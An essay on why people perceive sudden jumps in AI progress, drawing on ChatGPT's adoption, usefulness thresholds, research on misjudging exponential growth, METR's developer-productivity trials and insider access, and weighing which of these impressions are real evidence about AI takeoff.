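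The response to ChatGPT surprised the people who had built it. In a betting pool described in an account reprinted by Willison (2023), OpenAI staff guessed how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* cites two people with knowledge of the figures who said it had more than 30 million users after two months, while MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million. Willison (2025) recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it".

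When ChatGPT was released, public attention to AI jumped far more than its capability did. Most users had never tried GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so they saw more than two years of progress at once. OpenAI's staff had seen the same progress in small steps, and some expected the public to find ChatGPT boring.

Every release has a weaker version of this effect. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year. Someone who tries the best model every four months sees steps of about 5 points, while someone who tries it every two years sees steps of about 28, which is more than the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Both are watching the same steady trend, and the size of the step depends on how long they waited, so it isn't evidence of whether progress is sudden or gradual.

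### When a tool becomes worth using

People also notice a sudden change when a tool becomes reliable enough to use. Suppose a programming task takes an hour by hand. With AI, the programmer spends half an hour explaining the task and checking the result, and if the result is wrong, still has to spend the hour. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the average time in minutes is

30 + 60(1 − *p*)

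| AI's success rate | Average time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72 minutes | −12 minutes |
| 49% | 60.6 minutes | −0.6 minutes |
| 51% | 59.4 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 70% | 48 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 24 minutes |

A programmer who cares only about time would never use the AI at 49% and would use it for every such task at 51%, although the difference is about a minute. The programmer's working day therefore changes suddenly even though the benefit grows gradually.

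Thresholds differ between tasks because checking a short script is quicker than checking a bank's payment software. Many sudden changes in people's habits can therefore add up to a smooth rise in AI use across the economy. But many people doing similar work with the same models may cross the threshold at about the same time.

Something like this seems to have happened to programmers at the end of 2025. According to Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, the share of developers with a favourable view of AI tools had fallen from 70% to 60% in that year's Stack Overflow survey. Two thirds complained of output that was "almost right but not quite". In October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said coding agents were overhyped. *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026) recounts that by late January he was writing about a phase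 shift. Better models had come out in between, but opinions changed much more abruptly than benchmark scores did.

These users were right that something had changed. As in the example of the ten-step task, a modest gain in reliability can make a useless tool useful. The change also matters for takeoff, because AI research involves a lot of programming and the labs' own researchers were using the same tools. But tools would cross such thresholds under steady progress too, and crossing one is not evidence that the next is close.

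### Misjudging exponential growth

In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an index's values for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate intuitively its value five years later. These numbers grow about 2.7-fold each year, so the index would reach about 22,000 if the growth continued. Nine out of ten participants estimated less than half of that.

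In a follow-up study, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar explain that people did extend the series exponentially, but most used only about a fifth of the true exponent. For the series above, this means multiplying by about 1.2 each year instead of 2.7, which gives an answer of about 400. People did even worse with graphs. Showing them more years of data did not help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*.

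*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) presents the original experiment as flawed research that became influential. One problem is that no one can tell from five numbers whether growth will continue. Most things that grow exponentially slow down eventually, so a low guess may reflect sensible caution as well as poor arithmetic.

Later experiments avoided this problem by stating the growth rate. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele told Swiss students that a country had 974 cases of a disease, growing by 26% a day. After 30 days there would be about a million cases, but the median guess was 15,000. Another group read that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate, and their median guess was 256,000. When they were instead asked how long it would take to reach a million cases, the median answer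 was 30 days, which is correct.

The bias therefore depends a lot on the question. People who badly underestimate what AI will be able to do in three years may still make a reasonable guess about when it will reach a particular level, provided they know how fast it is improving.

The way a chart is drawn also affects how well people anticipate exponential growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The volunteers underestimated it most when the chart had an ordinary scale with room for a much larger outbreak, which made the early growth look flat. They did much better with a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line.

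AI charts can mislead in the same way. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 4 minutes. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at 14.5 hours, but Dubach gives a revised figure of about 12 hours. On a chart with a linear scale, GPT-4 would be less than 1% as high as Opus, and the curve would seem to turn sharply upward just before the present. A chart drawn at any earlier date would have shown the same sharp turn just before that date, because every exponential curve looks like this on a linear scale.

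A chart can therefore make people think that a jump has just begun. But the bias itself leads people to expect too little from the next models, because they underestimate exponential growth. It can help explain why the results of 2022 so surprised people who had made forecasts in 2021, but not why anyone expects foom. Perhaps people who have had several such surprises begin to expect bigger ones, though none of these experiments tested that.

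### Feeling faster and being faster

People can also misjudge how much AI is currently helping them. The best-known evidence is METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each, and a virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

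| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The measured result had a 95% interval of 2% to 39% more time, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about AI's effect on completion time.

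Screen recordings suggest that the extra time with AI went into writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output, while developers spent less time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease. The projects were large and old, with more than a million lines of code on average, and the developers knew them very well. AI could easily have saved time on a new project or on unfamiliar code.

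METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time taken by either group.

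These figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, especially as METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence about how much.

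Taking 18% less time makes a person about 1.2 times as fast. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working about three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. Some of the gap between 1.2 and 3 must come from better models and different kinds of work. But people can also use AI to quickly do things they would not otherwise have bothered with, which feels very productive but adds less value.

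Developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5, which is a large error but only a limited argument against later reports. They thought they were 1.25 times as fast when they were about 0.84 times as fast. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their twelvefold gain by the same factor, the true gain would still be about eightfold. But nobody has measured whether the error grows with the reported gain, so people's sense of their own speed is poor evidence unless somebody also times the work.

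### What insiders can see

Employees of frontier labs often use a model months before the public does. OpenAI was already developing GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT, and some staff wanted to wait and release the chatbot with GPT-4, according to *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024). OpenAI employees who expected a large improvement in early 2023 had good evidence that outsiders lacked.

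But a lead of this kind makes the future look dramatic at any rate of progress. If time horizons double every four and a half months, an insider with a six-month lead uses a model whose horizon is 2.5 times that of the best public model. That ratio stays the same as long as growth continues at that pace. To learn whether progress is accelerating, an insider has to compare several successive internal models, as METR did at Anthropic.

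Access to a model also does little to help people predict what the world will do with it. OpenAI's staff knew more about ChatGPT than anyone else, yet even the highest guess in their betting pool was too low by a factor of ten. An insider's claims about what an unreleased model can do therefore deserve more weight than their claims about its effect on the economy or politics.

If an insider says that a much better model is coming, the public can usually check the claim within a year by testing the model. A claim that internal results point to an intelligence explosion in 2028 is much harder to check before it matters, particularly when the company keeps the results secret.

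### Money, marketing and shared opinions

AI companies gain when investors and customers expect rapid progress. Within months of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI had a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. This incentive is a reason to be careful with companies' predictions, but there is little direct evidence of how far it distorts them, and companies sometimes undersell their progress. OpenAI played down ChatGPT at its launch, and Anthropic's public statements in August 2026 somewhat understated how much AI was speeding up its research.

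In METR's 2025 trial, machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier labs, gave almost the same average forecast of AI's benefit to programmers as economists did. Both groups could earn money for accuracy. This is only a small test, but if a financial interest in AI were the main cause of exaggerated expectations, the machine-learning experts should have overestimated the benefit more. A more likely cause is that both groups had seen the same evidence. Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% or 56% faster, but on artificial tasks that were easier for AI than work on a large existing project.

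The same thing can happen in a group of friends or colleagues who all expect a jump. Suppose five people each have an independent piece of evidence that is twice as likely if a jump is coming as if it isn't. Together, their evidence favours a jump by 32 to 1. If all five are instead relying on the same report, their evidence favours a jump by only 2 to 1, but the group may feel just as confident.

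Sceptics are open to the same problems, since a critic can build a career on doubting AI and a group of doubters can pass the same few arguments around. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a paper about an older survey of experts, reports that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether doubters were staying away, the researchers pressed 28 people who had not replied. Only three answered, and none of them expected human-level AI later than the average respondent in their group. This is weak evidence that doubters were not staying away, because the 25 who still did not answer may have been the strongest doubters.

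Many of the people who refused to take part in METR's second trial were the keenest users of AI. Enthusiasts may therefore be underrepresented in experiments that take AI away from people, and overrepresented in surveys about the distant future.

People can also become too sceptical after seeing AI fail. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2015 experiment in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after watching it at work, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. It also cites evidence of the opposite error, in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident.

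Sceptical forecasts can be wrong too. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and found that growth had already passed its fastest point. Later measurements in 2026 showed progress speeding up instead. They said they were only trying to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast themselves. They were right that very different curves can fit the same data, and that also applies to forecasts of an explosion.

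A change of mind is usually better evidence than a repeated opinion, whichever side it comes from. Karpathy publicly doubted coding agents three months before he praised them, so habit or loyalty to an earlier view can't explain his praise.

### Which feelings are evidence

A feeling is evidence for a jump only if people are more likely to have it when a jump is coming than when progress is steady. Suppose someone gives a jump a 30% chance, and then a friend says that the latest model feels like a huge leap. If 90% of users would say this before a jump and 80% would say it during steady progress, the chance rises only to about 33%. Now suppose that instead an insider reports that each of the last four internal models, built at equal intervals, brought a bigger improvement than the one before. If that report is three times as likely before a jump as during steady progress, the chance rises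 from 30% to 56%.

| Source of the feeling | Would people have it under steady progress? | What it reveals about takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| A new release | Yes | Very little, unless the steps get larger while the time between releases stays the same |
| A tool that becomes worth using | Yes, at a different time for each kind of work | A real gain in usefulness, which matters most if the work is AI research |
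| Misjudged exponential growth | Yes | Nothing about whether growth is accelerating |
| A sense of working faster | Yes, and some people had it while they were slower | Little, unless somebody times the work |
| Access to unreleased models | Yes, because insiders are always ahead | A lot, if they compare several successive models |
| Money and shared opinions | Yes | Nothing beyond the evidence that people in the group obtained separately |
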